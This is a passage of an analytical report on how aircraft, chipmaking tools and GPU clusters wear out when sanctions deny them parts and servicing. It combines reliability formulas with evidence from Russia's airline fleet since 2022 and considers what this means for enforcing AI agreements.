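# How fast installed technology wears out when spare parts and servicing are denied

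## What maintenance supplies and what a cut-off removes

Aircraft, chipmaking machines and computer clusters need parts, skilled work, software and technical information to keep running, and their makers supply much of this. Governments can use that dependence to put pressure on buyers. An export ban usually starts with new equipment, but it can also forbid makers to repair, update or supply parts for equipment that a buyer already owns. How fast such a ban works is an open question. If a country or company lost all outside parts and service today, how much of its equipment would still work in one, three and ten years?

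The installed base is all the equipment of a given kind that has already been delivered and is in use. A ban on sales does not remove it. Export controls kept the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, out of China, but older ones already inside the country kept operating (Tom's Hardware, *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*). Chinese firms rely on 343 such machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026). After a cut-off, the installed base shrinks through attrition, as machines fail and nobody repairs or replaces them. The working fraction is the share of the original base that can still do its job.

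Two honest observers could report different working fractions for the same fleet, because "able to do its job" can be interpreted in different ways. An airliner can keep flying after it has passed the limits its maker set. A lithography machine can keep printing, but more slowly and with more defects. A cluster that has lost a fifth of its processors can still train a model, given more time. In *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects chip factories that lose their suppliers' support to face higher costs and slower expansion first, while their production lines keep running.

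Published forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different machines. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that one year without the maker's service would significantly degrade China's more advanced lithography machines. A year after sanctions hit Russian aviation, Dagaeva (2023) wrote in *Turbulent Times* that Russia would probably still have 70 percent of its foreign-made airliners by 2025. Neither source shows a calculation behind its forecast.

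### The work that keeps a machine running

GlobalSpec's *Maintenance Management* defines preventive maintenance as work that technicians do at set intervals or on set criteria to make failure less likely. Corrective maintenance restores a machine after it fails. An operator short of supplies can put off preventive work, though this leads to more failures later. Putting off corrective work leaves the machine broken.

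Both draw on the same supplies. Consumables are materials that a machine uses up. Replaceable modules are units that a technician can swap on site, sending the faulty one away for repair. In an overhaul, a workshop takes a major assembly apart, inspects it and rebuilds it. A life-limited part is one that the operator must replace or overhaul after a set number of hours or cycles, even if it still works. The table gives examples from three machines. The GPU server is a computer built around graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. A cluster links many such servers.

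| | Airliner | Lithography machine | GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive maintenance | Airframe inspection after a set number of flight hours | Scheduled recalibration | Cleaning filters, checking coolant |
| Corrective maintenance | Mending a leaking hydraulic line | Fixing a failed wafer-handling robot | Replacing a GPU that returns errors |
| Consumable | Tyres | Laser gas | Air filters |
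| Replaceable module | Flight computer | Laser light source | Power supply |
| Overhaul | Stripping and rebuilding an engine | Rebuilding the stage that carries the wafer | Rare; the nearest thing is workshop repair of a circuit board |
| Life-limited part | Turbine disk | Laser chamber rated for a number of pulses | None in the strict sense; a solid-state drive with a rated amount of writing comes closest |

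Life-limited parts matter most in aviation, where the limits have legal force. US rules, in eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*, apply the term to any part with a mandatory replacement limit in its design or manuals. For engines, the FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2022) lists disks, hubs and shafts as typical examples and measures their lives in flight cycles. According to the American aerospace trade body AIA, the limit takes each part out of service before it can cause a hazardous engine effect. Most parts that reach their limit must therefore still be sound, so a government willing to accept more danger can keep them in use longer by raising the limit. Moving parts between aircraft helps less than it seems to, because a used disk provides only its remaining cycles.

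A GPU server has no such expiry date. Its parts fail at scattered times, so a cut-off cluster should shrink gradually. The exception is a common-cause failure, in which a single defect or condition, such as a bad batch of power supplies or a contaminated cooling loop, disables many units in the same period.

Lithography machines depend far more on their makers. Vendor servicing, meaning maintenance by the maker with its own engineers, parts, software, diagnostic tools and technical data, is continuous in chip factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes full-time staff from the Dutch lithography company ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron who calibrate tools and swap parts inside customers' plants. CNAS, citing one unnamed expert, reports that ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, and *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk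 and Torres, 2026) gives the same interval. This is consistent with continuous servicing if resident engineers do the daily work and the six months refer to larger scheduled jobs. ASML's revenue also suggests that customers depend on its servicing. TrendForce reports that maintaining and upgrading machines already sold brought the company €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 percent of its revenue.

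In computing, an interruption is any event that stops a job, whether or not it permanently damages hardware. The job may restart on the same machines within the hour. A permanent failure removes a device from use until someone repairs it or replaces a part, so only permanent failures shrink the installed base. The annualized failure rate expresses the number of either as a yearly percentage. For example, if 25 of 10,000 GPUs fail permanently in a month, the rate is 3 percent. The mean time to failure is the average running time before a device, or a job spread over many devices, fails. It is much shorter for the job, since a fault in any one device can stop the whole job.

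### Four things a cut-off can remove

A manufacturer supplies parts, skilled people, software and licences, and technical data. A ban can cover any of these, and the European Union's sanctions on Russian aviation cover all four. *Restrictive measures Russia*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains their scope.

EU manufacturers may not release engines or components to anyone in Russia, or issue certificates for them. The ban on "technical assistance" covers training, advice and even spoken help, and EU nationals may not work on Russian-operated aircraft anywhere in the world. Since June 2023 the rules have also forbidden EU companies to license intellectual property or trade secrets for aviation goods to Russian users. Technical data falls under the same ban, so a manufacturer may not send manuals or service bulletins, or let a Russian customer keep using its information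 system, even where safety is at stake. A manufacturer may receive and investigate a Russian airline's report of a fault, but may not send back repair instructions.

American legislators have drafted something similar for chipmaking tools. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, defines servicing to include on-site and remote calibration, repair, software and firmware updates, training and troubleshooting. The bill is not yet law, but on 4 December 2026 Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had softened the servicing ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get US permission to service restricted tools in China.

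Services usually stop before goods do. In 2022 the EU let suppliers deliver aircraft parts to Russia until 28 March under contracts signed before 26 February. EBAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that there was no transition period for repair, overhaul or inspection. According to Dagaeva, Russian airlines lost technical support, foreign software and insurance within days.

Machines seldom stop as soon as a supply is cut off. A machine goes out of use only when it next needs the missing supply and the operator has neither a stock nor a substitute. An operator who uses five power supplies a month and has sixty on the shelf will not run out for a year. Software can cause the earliest trouble, because a program that must renew its licence or check in with the maker's server fails on a date that no store of spare parts can postpone. Many products have no such check, and for these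 the loss of updates causes problems slowly.

Losing the maker's engineers could cause problems within months if they normally visit every six months. But ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally. These engineers would stay if their employers left, and Chinese factories could hire them. Parts are the harder problem in that account, because hiring engineers doesn't replace a worn-out laser. Losing technical data probably takes longest to matter, because the manuals on file remain correct for the machine as delivered and fall short only when a new kind of fault appears.

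Losing access to software and visiting specialists can cause the first stoppages, but in most fleets the supply of parts probably determines how long the equipment lasts.

### How the target holds out

A target has four defences: stockpiles, cannibalization, local repair and leakage.

Stockpiling parts depends on having warning of a cut-off. The MATCH Act as introduced would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. Officials who want the extension must certify that it serves national security despite the risk of further stockpiling. Fedasiuk and Torres describe how Chinese chipmakers bought lithography equipment in quantity during a two-year window before the Netherlands tightened its rules in September 2024. Even with warning, a buyer has to guess which parts will break, so a stockpile may hold the wrong mix.

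Cannibalization means taking working parts from one machine to keep another running. Dagaeva reports that Russia had legalized the practice for airliners by early 2023. It works best when machines break in different ways. If ten identical machines each lack a different part, stripping one gets the other nine running, but stripping gains nothing if all ten lack the same part. Having many identical machines also helps, so cannibalization suits a cluster of many thousands of GPUs better than a few hundred lithography machines of various models and ages.

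Local repair includes both servicing machines and making substitute parts. It is the only defence that can improve with time, as technicians learn and workshops copy more components. ChinaTalk names a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, that might supply replacements for foreign light sources in lithography machines, and describes a busy trade in parts from unauthorized vendors who work from leaked designs. TrendForce is more doubtful, arguing that outside repairers would struggle to reproduce the precision components, proprietary software and process settings of high-end tools.

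Leakage consists of parts or services that reach the target despite the ban. In early 2023, Turkish firms were still servicing Aeroflot's jets after the United States had threatened fines and prison, according to Dagaeva. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with its chips into China, as Faisal reports. Even a small amount of leakage can maintain a large installation. At the 3 percent failure rate in the example above, a smuggler could maintain a cluster of 10,000 GPUs by bringing in about 300 a year, whereas building the cluster would require smuggling all 10,000.

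### Denial of supplies and AI agreements

How quickly hardware fails without support matters for proposed international agreements to limit AI development. One proposed response to a violation is to deny the violator further chips, parts and service, but a government that breaks an agreement keeps the clusters it already has. If denial disabled a tenth of its processors a year and the forbidden project took eight months, the government would finish with about 93 percent of its hardware still running. Denial would then come too late to stop the project, though it would still keep the violator from expanding or buying newer chips while its rivals did both. If clusters instead failed within weeks of losing vendor support, the threat of denial would be a strong deterrent. Anyone relying on denial to enforce an agreement needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and even a rough figure,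 like the one in the estimate for AI clusters near the end, is much better than none.

Most of the evidence comes from machines other than AI hardware. The longest record comes from airliners, in Iran since 1979 and in Russia since 2022, under bans that restricted supplies but didn't stop them entirely. Chipmaking tools in China are partly cut off, since American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service advanced Chinese factories but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. Operators of large GPU clusters have published detailed failure records, but their sites had spare parts in stock and support from the manufacturer. Some AI hardware already runs without its maker's support. Almost nobody outside the sanctioned countries has observed a large AI cluster running for years while fully denied parts and servicing, so any estimate has to combine failure rates from well-supplied clusters with the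 experience of fleets that lost their suppliers.

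## The arithmetic of a fleet without spare parts

The simplest model of a cut-off fleet needs two numbers. N is the number of machines working at the start. λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a working machine fails permanently. Suppose that λ is the same for every machine, that it never changes, and that nobody repairs anything. The fleet then loses a fixed proportion of whatever still works, as a radioactive sample does, and the number working after t years is

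W(t) = N·exp(−λt)

Dividing by N gives the fraction of the fleet still working. At an illustrative hazard λ of 10 percent a year, 90 percent of the fleet works after one year, 74 percent after three and 37 percent after ten. Half the fleet has failed after 0.69/λ years, which is about seven years at 10 percent and 23 years at 3 percent. When λ is low, it nearly equals the annualized failure rate for permanent failures.

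The formula gives an average, and large fleets stay close to it. At a 10 percent annual failure rate, about 6,065 of 10,000 machines should survive five years, give or take 50, while a fleet of 20 should have 12 left, give or take two. The margins are this narrow only on the assumption that each machine fails independently of the others.

### Age, wear and fixed limits

Few real machines have a constant hazard. Engineers often describe a bathtub curve: failures are common at first, as manufacturing defects show up, then settle at a low level for years, then climb as parts wear out. The usual tool for describing such changes is the Weibull distribution, which Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions*, use to generate failures in a simulated fleet. In its basic form, the share of new machines that reach age t is

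exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η (eta) is the characteristic life, the age by which 63 percent of machines have failed, and β (beta) determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is exactly 1, and rises if β is above 1. When β is 1, the formula reduces to the simple one, with λ = 1/η. No single β produces a whole bathtub curve, so analysts use different values for different stages of life. Diaz and colleagues also include an initial period in which nothing fails. The table shows the share of new machines still working when the characteristic life is ten years.

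| Age in years | β = 0.5 (early failures) | β = 1 (constant hazard) | β = 3 (wear-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 90% | over 99% |
| 5 | 49% | 61% | 88% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 15 | 29% | 22% | 3% |

A fleet is seldom new when a ban begins, and its age matters if its machines wear out. In the last column, a new fleet keeps 88 percent of its machines for five years, while a fleet already five years old keeps only 42 percent over the next five. Under a constant hazard, both fleets would keep the same share. A failure rate measured during a fleet's first years may be too high for predicting later failures because it includes early defects that will not recur, or too low because it excludes wear that has yet to begin.

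Life-limited parts behave differently again. If every machine received its part on the same day and the limit is L years of normal use, the whole fleet stops on one day L years later. That is a cliff. In practice operators buy and overhaul machines at different times, so the remaining lives are spread out. If they are spread evenly from zero to L, the fleet shrinks in a straight line:

W(t) = N·(1 − t/L)

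With an eight-year limit, half the fleet has stopped after four years and all of it after eight. A constant hazard with the same initial loss rate, 12.5 percent a year, would leave 37 percent working after eight years. If machines also fail at random at a constant rate λ, the share still working is the linearly declining share under the eight-year limit multiplied by exp(−λt).

The limits are based on use rather than calendar time, so a part used half as often lasts twice as long. Moving parts from parked aircraft to those still flying has a similar effect. If a hundred airliners have an average of four years left on their engine disks, the fleet has 400 aircraft-years in total, enough to fly all hundred for four years or fifty for eight.

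### Stock, repair and leakage

A fleet at full strength uses up λN parts a year. A stock of S spares therefore keeps it at full strength for about

S/(λN) years

after which the decline starts as if the ban had just begun. A fleet of 10,000 machines with a 10 percent hazard and 1,000 spares loses nothing for a year.

Spares can also fail once installed, as *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) points out, so a full calculation has to count replacements of replacements. This doesn't change the result if the failure rate is constant, because a new part is as likely to fail as an old one. But if parts become more likely to fail as they age, new spares lower the average age of the parts in use, and the stock lasts somewhat longer.

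A bigger error comes from misjudging λ. GAO's *Military Aircraft* (2001), from the US Congress's audit agency, describes a skid detector on the C-5 transport aircraft whose failures rose by 50 percent, and the Air Force ran out of the part before it could order more. In the formula, a 50 percent rise in λ cuts the life of a stock by a third. Demand is also lumpier than the model implies. *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) notes that real demand for spares often poorly fits a Poisson process, the usual planning assumption that failures arrive at random at a steady average rate.

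Local repair lowers the rate of decline. If local technicians can mend a share ρ (rho) of failures, only the rest are permanent, and the hazard λ falls to λ(1−ρ). Mending 60 percent of failures cuts a 10 percent annual hazard to 4 percent and raises the working fraction after ten years from 37 to 67 percent. Equal gains in ρ cut the hazard by a larger proportion as ρ rises, so going from 90 to 95 percent halves it. The formula assumes that the workshop can keep up with failures. If it can mend only a fixed number of machines a year, its effect is like that of a fixed supply of parts, and the leakage calculation fits better.

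Suppose that r usable parts a year get past the ban, each restoring one machine. The fleet loses λW machines a year and regains r, so it shrinks only until the two are equal:

W(t) = r/λ + (N − r/λ)·exp(−λt)

If r smuggled parts arrive each year and the annual failure hazard is λ, the fleet settles at r/λ machines rather than falling to zero. Each part keeps a machine running for 1/λ years on average, so at a 10 percent hazard, 200 parts a year sustain 2,000 machines indefinitely.

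To combine all three defences, write λ′ for λ(1−ρ). Full strength lasts T = S/(λ′N − r) years, and after that

W(t) = r/λ′ + (N − r/λ′)·exp(−λ′(t − T))

If r is at least λ′N, the fleet never declines. The next table applies the formula to 10,000 machines with a 10 percent hazard.

| Defence | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0% |
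| 1,000 spares | 100% | 82% | 41% | 0% |
| Local repair of 60% of failures | 96% | 89% | 67% | 0% |
| Leakage of 200 parts a year | 92% | 79% | 49% | 20% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 91% | 50% |

The defences work far better together than separately. Repair cuts the annual need from 1,000 parts to 400, and smuggling covers half of that, so a stock that would have lasted one year lasts five. The result also depends heavily on the share of failures technicians can repair, which is the least certain number. If they could repair only 30 percent, the 91 percent in the bottom row would drop to 69 percent. A forecast that uses the failure rate but ignores repair and smuggling could easily be wrong by a factor of two after ten years.

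### What swapping parts can gain

So far a machine has been a single unit that works or doesn't. Cannibalization depends on what is inside it. Take a machine with three essential parts that fail at 4, 3 and 3 percent a year. The machine works only while all three do, so its chance of surviving t years is

exp(−0.04t) × exp(−0.03t) × exp(−0.03t) = exp(−0.10t)

Without swapping parts between machines, the failure rates of each machine's parts add up. Machines fail at a rate of 10 percent a year, and 61 percent of the fleet still works after five years.

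Most of the dead machines still contain two good parts. If mechanics can move parts freely, they can assemble as many complete machines as there are working examples of the scarcest part. That is the part failing at 4 percent, and exp(−0.04 × 5) is 82 percent. For a machine with k essential parts, the general formulas are

Without swapping: W(t) = N·exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)t)

With perfect swapping: W(t) = N·exp(−λₘₐₓ·t)

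where λₘₐₓ is the hazard of the worst part.

Swapping parts between machines helps most when failures are spread evenly across the parts. If a machine has ten parts that each fail at 1 percent a year, its total hazard is 10 percent a year, and without swapping 61 percent of the fleet is still working after five years. Perfect swapping raises that to 95 percent. If instead one part fails at 9 percent a year and two others at half a percent each, the total hazard is the same, but perfect swapping raises the five-year figure only to 64 percent.

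Machines that contain several copies of the same part gain the most from swapping parts. If a server needs all eight of its GPUs, and each has a 3 percent annual hazard, the server's annual hazard is 24 percent, ignoring its other parts. Without swapping, only 30 percent of servers survive five years. With swapping, good GPUs from failed servers replace failed GPUs in others, so the fleet shrinks at 3 percent a year and 86 percent of servers are still working after five years.

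Swapping also changes which spares are worth having. In the three-part example, about five spares of the least reliable part per hundred machines, used over five years, would slow the fleet's decline from 4 to 3 percent a year. Spares of the other two parts would go unused, because the fleet has a surplus of both after five years.

The theory goes back to *Cannibalization in multicomponent systems and the theory of reliability* (Hirsch, Meisner and Boll, 1968), which models a system where many locations use the same type of part. When a part fails and no spare is left, mechanics move working parts between locations so that the shortage falls where it does least harm. The expected state of the system then depends only on how many parts of each type still work, and the scarcest type sets the limit, as in the three-part example.

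Later work used less idealized models. *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (Simon, 1972) allowed for restrictions on which swaps are possible. *Generalized multicomponent systems under cannibalization* (Hochberg, 1973) added parts that work partially, which suits equipment that slows down before it stops.

### Swapping in practice

The best direct evidence that swapping parts between aircraft matters is an experiment the US Army ran in 1987. According to GAO, the Army made some helicopter units stop cannibalizing, and their readiness rates fell by more than 25 percent. The rates recovered when the practice resumed. These units still had a working supply system, so the effect would probably be larger in a fleet without one.

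Cannibalization also adds maintenance work. The US Navy and Air Force reported about 850,000 cannibalizations in fiscal years 1996 to 2000, which took some 5.3 million extra hours of maintenance. That is about six hours each, and together the work of more than 500 full-time mechanics for five years. The true totals are higher, since as many as half of the Navy's cannibalizations may have gone unreported and the Army kept no overall count. Curtin (2001), in *Military Aircraft*, testimony to Congress for the same agency, explains that an ordinary repair has two steps, removing the broken part and installing a new one. Cannibalization has four, because mechanics must also take the good part out of the donor and later put a new one back. The B-1B bomber needed 85 cannibalizations per 100 flights.

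A cut-off operator would skip the fourth step, since no new part is coming. The labour also depends on how often machines break. A thousand of the three-part machines would need about 270 swaps in five years. At six extra hours per swap, that is about 1,600 hours, less than a year's work for one mechanic. Labour is a serious limit for warplanes, which break often and are hard to take apart, but it need not be one for simpler, modular equipment.

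Some parts cannot be swapped between machines. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002), a paper on naval aviation, cites an estimate that about a quarter of the parts on the F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalize, compared with only ten or so on the A-10 attack aircraft. In the formula, the parts that mechanics cannot move can be treated as one large part whose hazard is the sum of theirs. If the two 3 percent parts in the example were fixed in place, the fleet would decline at 6 percent, and 74 percent of it would work after five years instead of 82 percent.

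Hoover and colleagues' own model is less useful for a complete cut-off. It calculates readiness as the average time an aircraft works between failures, divided by that time plus the average time spent on repairs and waiting for parts. Cannibalization shortens the wait. In their example, a squadron finds three quarters of the parts it needs on the shelf and waits five days for the rest. Without cannibalization, about 43 percent of its aircraft would be ready. Reaching 60 percent requires roughly seven cannibalizations per 100 flight hours. But they assume that swapping takes no time, that a donor always has the required part, and that the share of aircraft serving as donors stays fixed. With no new parts arriving, donors run out of usable parts and that share has to grow.

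Removing parts also does damage. Mechanics told GAO that taking out one cockpit gauge means removing its wiring harness, and that doing this repeatedly wears out the wiring. Such damage would have to be common to speed up the fleet's decline much. If every tenth swap in the three-part example ruined a part of the scarcest type, the fleet would shrink by about 4.6 percent a year instead of 4, leaving 79 percent of it after five years.

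A part taken from another machine has already used up some of its life, and GAO cites research that it is more likely to fail early than a new one. Diaz and colleagues warn that swapping is less effective when a component is moved repeatedly or is near the end of its life, and they criticize earlier models for not tracking how long cannibalized components have been in use. Lost records are a serious problem for life-limited parts such as turbine disks. A mechanic who doesn't know how many cycles a disk has flown must either scrap it or guess how much life it has left.

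Incompatible versions split a fleet into smaller pools that cannot exchange parts, and in a smaller pool, failures are more likely to fall unevenly across part types. A pool of ten machines may lose four of one part and none of another. If stored parts fail as fast as those in use, splitting the three-part fleet into pools of ten cuts the share of machines working after five years from 82 to 75 percent. In pools of two, the share is 65 percent, barely better than with no swapping.

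Stripping machines for parts is less wasteful under a ban than in an ordinary fleet. GAO describes four Navy F/A-18 fighters stripped so thoroughly that people called them "wind chimes". They had not flown for 903 to 1,756 days, and a depot estimated that reassembling one would cost about $568,000, not counting missing parts that the squadron would have to supply. This was waste for the Navy because new parts would eventually have arrived, but an operator cut off from parts loses little by stripping a machine that would never have worked again.

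The same reasoning applies to Fisher and Brennan (1986), in whose simulation the best policies allowed swapping parts only when it was quick relative to repair or caused no delay. If the repair will never happen, almost any swap is quick by comparison. Together, these limits put a real fleet somewhere between the two formulas.

### When failures come together

All these formulas assume that failures are independent, but common-cause failures are not. During an overhaul, Army mechanics found a cracked gear in the transmission of a Chinook helicopter. In August 1999 the Army grounded all its Chinooks until it could replace the gears. This one defect created years' worth of demand for the same part at once, and the Army did not have enough transmissions even for normal monthly demand. GAO reports that 75 were still on back order in March 2001.

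When a shared defect makes a whole fleet fail at once, neither stored spares nor parts swapped from other machines will keep it running. A store sized for λN failures a year, where N is the number of machines and λ the yearly failure rate of each, cannot cover N failures in a week, and every donor machine has the same bad gear. Local repair may also fail if the fix requires a redesigned part. Computing hardware can have this kind of problem too. The operators of the supercomputer Titan had to replace thousands of its GPUs.

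Raising λ slightly does not capture the risk of a shared defect, because the losses come all at once. Suppose a fleet has a 2 percent chance each year of a defect that disables 60 percent of its machines. The average loss is 1.2 percent of the fleet a year, but over five years there is a 90 percent chance that no such defect appears and a 10 percent chance that the fleet loses more than half its machines. The target of a ban can reduce the danger by buying several models from different makers, though it then has fewer machines of each model to swap parts between. It can also keep using suspect machines. The Army grounded its Chinooks as a precaution, but a government under embargo might have inspected the gears and kept flying.

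## Russian airliners since 2022

For more than four years, Russian airlines have flown Western jets without lawful help from the companies that made them. In late February 2022, according to Dagaeva, Russia had 1,290 civil aircraft in use. About 70 percent were foreign-made, and these carried 95 percent of the country's air traffic. Western governments then banned the supply of aircraft, parts and technical help, and Boeing and Airbus ended their support. Foreign leasing companies wanted more than 500 jets back. They impounded 77 before Russia re-registered the rest and kept flying them.

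The ban on parts and servicing for Russian airliners is about as close to an experiment as sanctions get. It hit many airlines with different fleets on the same day, and anyone can follow the aircraft on public tracking sites. But its effect is hard to isolate, because the airlines needed fewer aircraft after losing most of their foreign routes at the same time, and because parts kept arriving.

### Counting the aircraft

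The published counts cover different groups of aircraft, so subtracting one from another can mislead. In *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*, the consultants Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni found that the commercial fleet in service shrank by 17 percent in 2022, and the number of long-haul widebody jets in service fell by 48 percent. They attributed the widebody decline to the loss of international business, so many of those jets were idle for lack of routes and not necessarily broken.

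Later losses had more to do with maintenance. The head of Rosaviatsiya, Russia's aviation regulator, said that airlines withdrew 58 aircraft in 2024 because of accidents or because nobody could repair them. That left 1,138 planes, according to The Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*. If all 58 were planes, the fleet shrank by nearly 5 percent in a year. If Dagaeva and the regulator counted the same kinds of aircraft, the fleet fell from 1,290 to 1,138 in about three years, a drop of 12 percent, and the 77 impounded jets account for about half of it.

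Passenger traffic fell in 2025 because the fleet had shrunk, according to the newspaper Izvestia, cited in Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *India Tied to Supply Chains Sending Sanctioned Aircraft Parts to Russia* reports that Russia had 838 passenger aircraft by May 2026, 460 of them Airbuses and Boeings. The 460 is not directly comparable with the roughly 900 foreign-made aircraft of 2022, because the older figure covers every foreign make and all civil aircraft, probably including many that never carried airline passengers.

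Kommersant's *Великий почин* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily, gives the most useful count. It found 130 aircraft idle at the largest airlines in June 2026, or 19.3 percent of their fleets. According to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Авіакомпанії РФ тримають на землі 19,3% парку*, reporters looked at the 11 airlines that carry over 90 percent of Russia's passengers, which have 673 aircraft between them. They used Flightradar24, a site that follows the signals aircraft broadcast, and similar services to count the jets that were not operating flights as of 28 June. People at the airlines and outside experts told them that having up to 10 percent of aircraft idle is normal in summer because of planned maintenance.

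BlackSeaNews' *Каждый пятый самолет крупнейших российских авиакомпаний не выходит в рейс* relays the figures for each airline. The first three airlines in the table form the state-controlled Aeroflot group, and Pobeda's numbers are the group's total minus those of the other two.

| Airline | Aircraft | Idle | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot | 171 | 7 | 4% |
| Rossiya | 136 | 30 | 22% |
| Pobeda | 42 | 0 | 0% |
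| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| Utair | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Ural Airlines | 51 | 10 | 20% |
| Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| Red Wings | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Azur Air | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Azimuth | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Smartavia | 13 | 3 | 23% |

The airlines add up to 671 aircraft, two short of Kommersant's total. Outside the Aeroflot group 93 of 322 were idle, or 29 percent.

Flight tracking shows that a jet isn't flying but not why. Two of Rossiya's jets had stopped flying only four days before the count, while others had been idle since 2022. Azimuth had just warned of a critical shortage of jet fuel, which grounds even working aircraft. A jet stripped for parts counts the same as one waiting for a single component, and the count excludes aircraft that airlines have already struck off.

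### Which aircraft stopped

At least 45 of the 130 idle jets are from the Airbus A320neo family, which has a newer type of engine than earlier A320s. S7 had 32 of them, Ural eight, Aeroflot three and Smartavia two. UNITED24 Media reports that the number of these jets in active use has fallen by about three quarters because their Pratt & Whitney engines need servicing that only the manufacturer can provide. SourceHere reports that S7 grounded 15 percent of its fleet in 2024, including 14 jets of this family, and cut its traffic by 19 percent. Eighteen months later, the share of its fleet that was idle had doubled.

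Many long-haul jets were also out of service. Rossiya was flying two of its eight Boeing 747s, Nordwind one of its four Boeing 777s, and Utair none of its three 767s. UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia’s Long-Haul Passenger Planes* reports that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign-made widebodies were working in February 2026. It adds that widebody parts are scarcer and more expensive because widebodies make up only about 16 percent of the world's fleet. An airline with three or four jets of one type also has few it can strip for parts.

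Assembling aircraft in Russia gave little protection. The Sukhoi Superjet 100 is a Russian regional jet with many Western components. Rossiya, Azimuth and Red Wings together had 117 of them, and 24 were idle. That share, about 21 percent, is slightly worse than the average for the whole tally.

The Aeroflot group, Russia's biggest airline company, kept almost all of its ordinary short-haul Boeings and Airbuses flying. The only idle jets at Aeroflot itself were A320neos and long-haul types, and its subsidiary Pobeda had none. Having many identical aircraft probably helped, as did state money. More parts for these common types also reached Russia than expected.

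### The record of the forecasts

Most forecasters had expected a collapse. Bayer (2022), in *Sanctions*, recalls that experts had expected Russian commercial aviation to last about two weeks. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, thought the fleet could operate without spare parts for "months rather than years". McMinn (2022), in *Russia Could Lose Two-Thirds of Its Fleet by 2025*, reported in May that half to two thirds of the fleet might be gone within three years. That November the American consultant Richard Aboulafia told Bayer that smuggled parts and cannibalization were "a six-to-12-month story", after which he expected something like a sudden collapse.

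All four predictions were wrong by a wide margin. When McMinn's deadline arrived, the regulator still listed 1,138 planes, and in mid-2026 four out of five jets at the largest airlines were flying. An aviation safety expert was also wrong when he or she told Radio Free Europe in early 2025 that the year might be the last for most foreign-made aircraft in Russia.

Stewart and two colleagues at the consultancy Oliver Wyman expected a slower decline, predicting that by 2033 the fleet would be 25 percent smaller than in January 2022. According to the Odessa Journal, the firm expected the initial fleet of 736 airliners to halve by 2026, then partly recover to 554 by 2033 as Russian-built replacements arrived. The firm also expected airlines to have dismantled 76 percent of their foreign aircraft for parts by then.

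The halving did not happen. Airlines are offering 122 million seats in 2026, as many as in 2021, according to UNITED24 Media. It is too early to check the forecast for 2033, but it looks reasonable, since a steady loss of 2.5 percent a year would shrink a fleet by 24 percent in 11 years.

In October 2025, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service was still warning that the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). The service has also forecast a loss of nearly 30 percent by 2030, Euromaidan Press' *Russia set to lose nearly 30% of its aircraft by 2030* reports.

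Dagaeva's forecast that 70 percent of the foreign-made aircraft would remain by 2025 was more accurate than most. About 83 percent of them were still on the register in early 2025, assuming every plane missing from the regulator's count was foreign-made. The share flying was lower and may have been close to 70 percent.

Russian airlines found considerable scope to obtain more spare parts and to change how they flew. Early forecasters seem to have assumed they would do neither, and so based their forecasts on the spares already in stock.

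### Flying less and stripping donors

In the first year, flying less did the most to ease the parts shortage. Russian airlines carried 128 million passengers in 2019, 43 percent of them on international flights, and 95 million in 2022. Stewart and colleagues calculated that the fleet was flying almost 28 percent fewer hours and cycles than in 2019, and they thought this mattered more at that stage than smuggled parts. At that pace, a part with a flight-hour limit lasts 39 percent longer. The relief was temporary, because seat capacity has returned to its 2021 level, leaving much less slack than in 2022.

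Airlines also took parts from idle aircraft, and had reportedly begun doing so by July 2022, months before the regulator allowed it. In The Insider's *We were flying with paper maps*, pilots and engineers describe the practice under pseudonyms. One pilot's former airline had 19 idle aircraft waiting to be repaired or stripped for parts. Aeroflot kept four of its five Airbus A350s flying partly by dismantling the fifth. Another pilot recalled a heavily stripped jet that sat without an engine in 2023. It returned to service after the airline bought new components and mechanics reassembled it.

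An aircraft stripped for parts is not always lost for good. An engineer told The Insider that the predicted mass cannibalization never really happened, because airlines could buy most parts if they paid enough. Still, in 2025 the cargo carrier Volga-Dnepr agreed to hand over eight Boeings to the Aeroflot group solely for dismantling, in a deal worth about $130 million and funded by Russia's National Wealth Fund. That price suggests Aeroflot could not easily get parts elsewhere.

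### Parts through third countries

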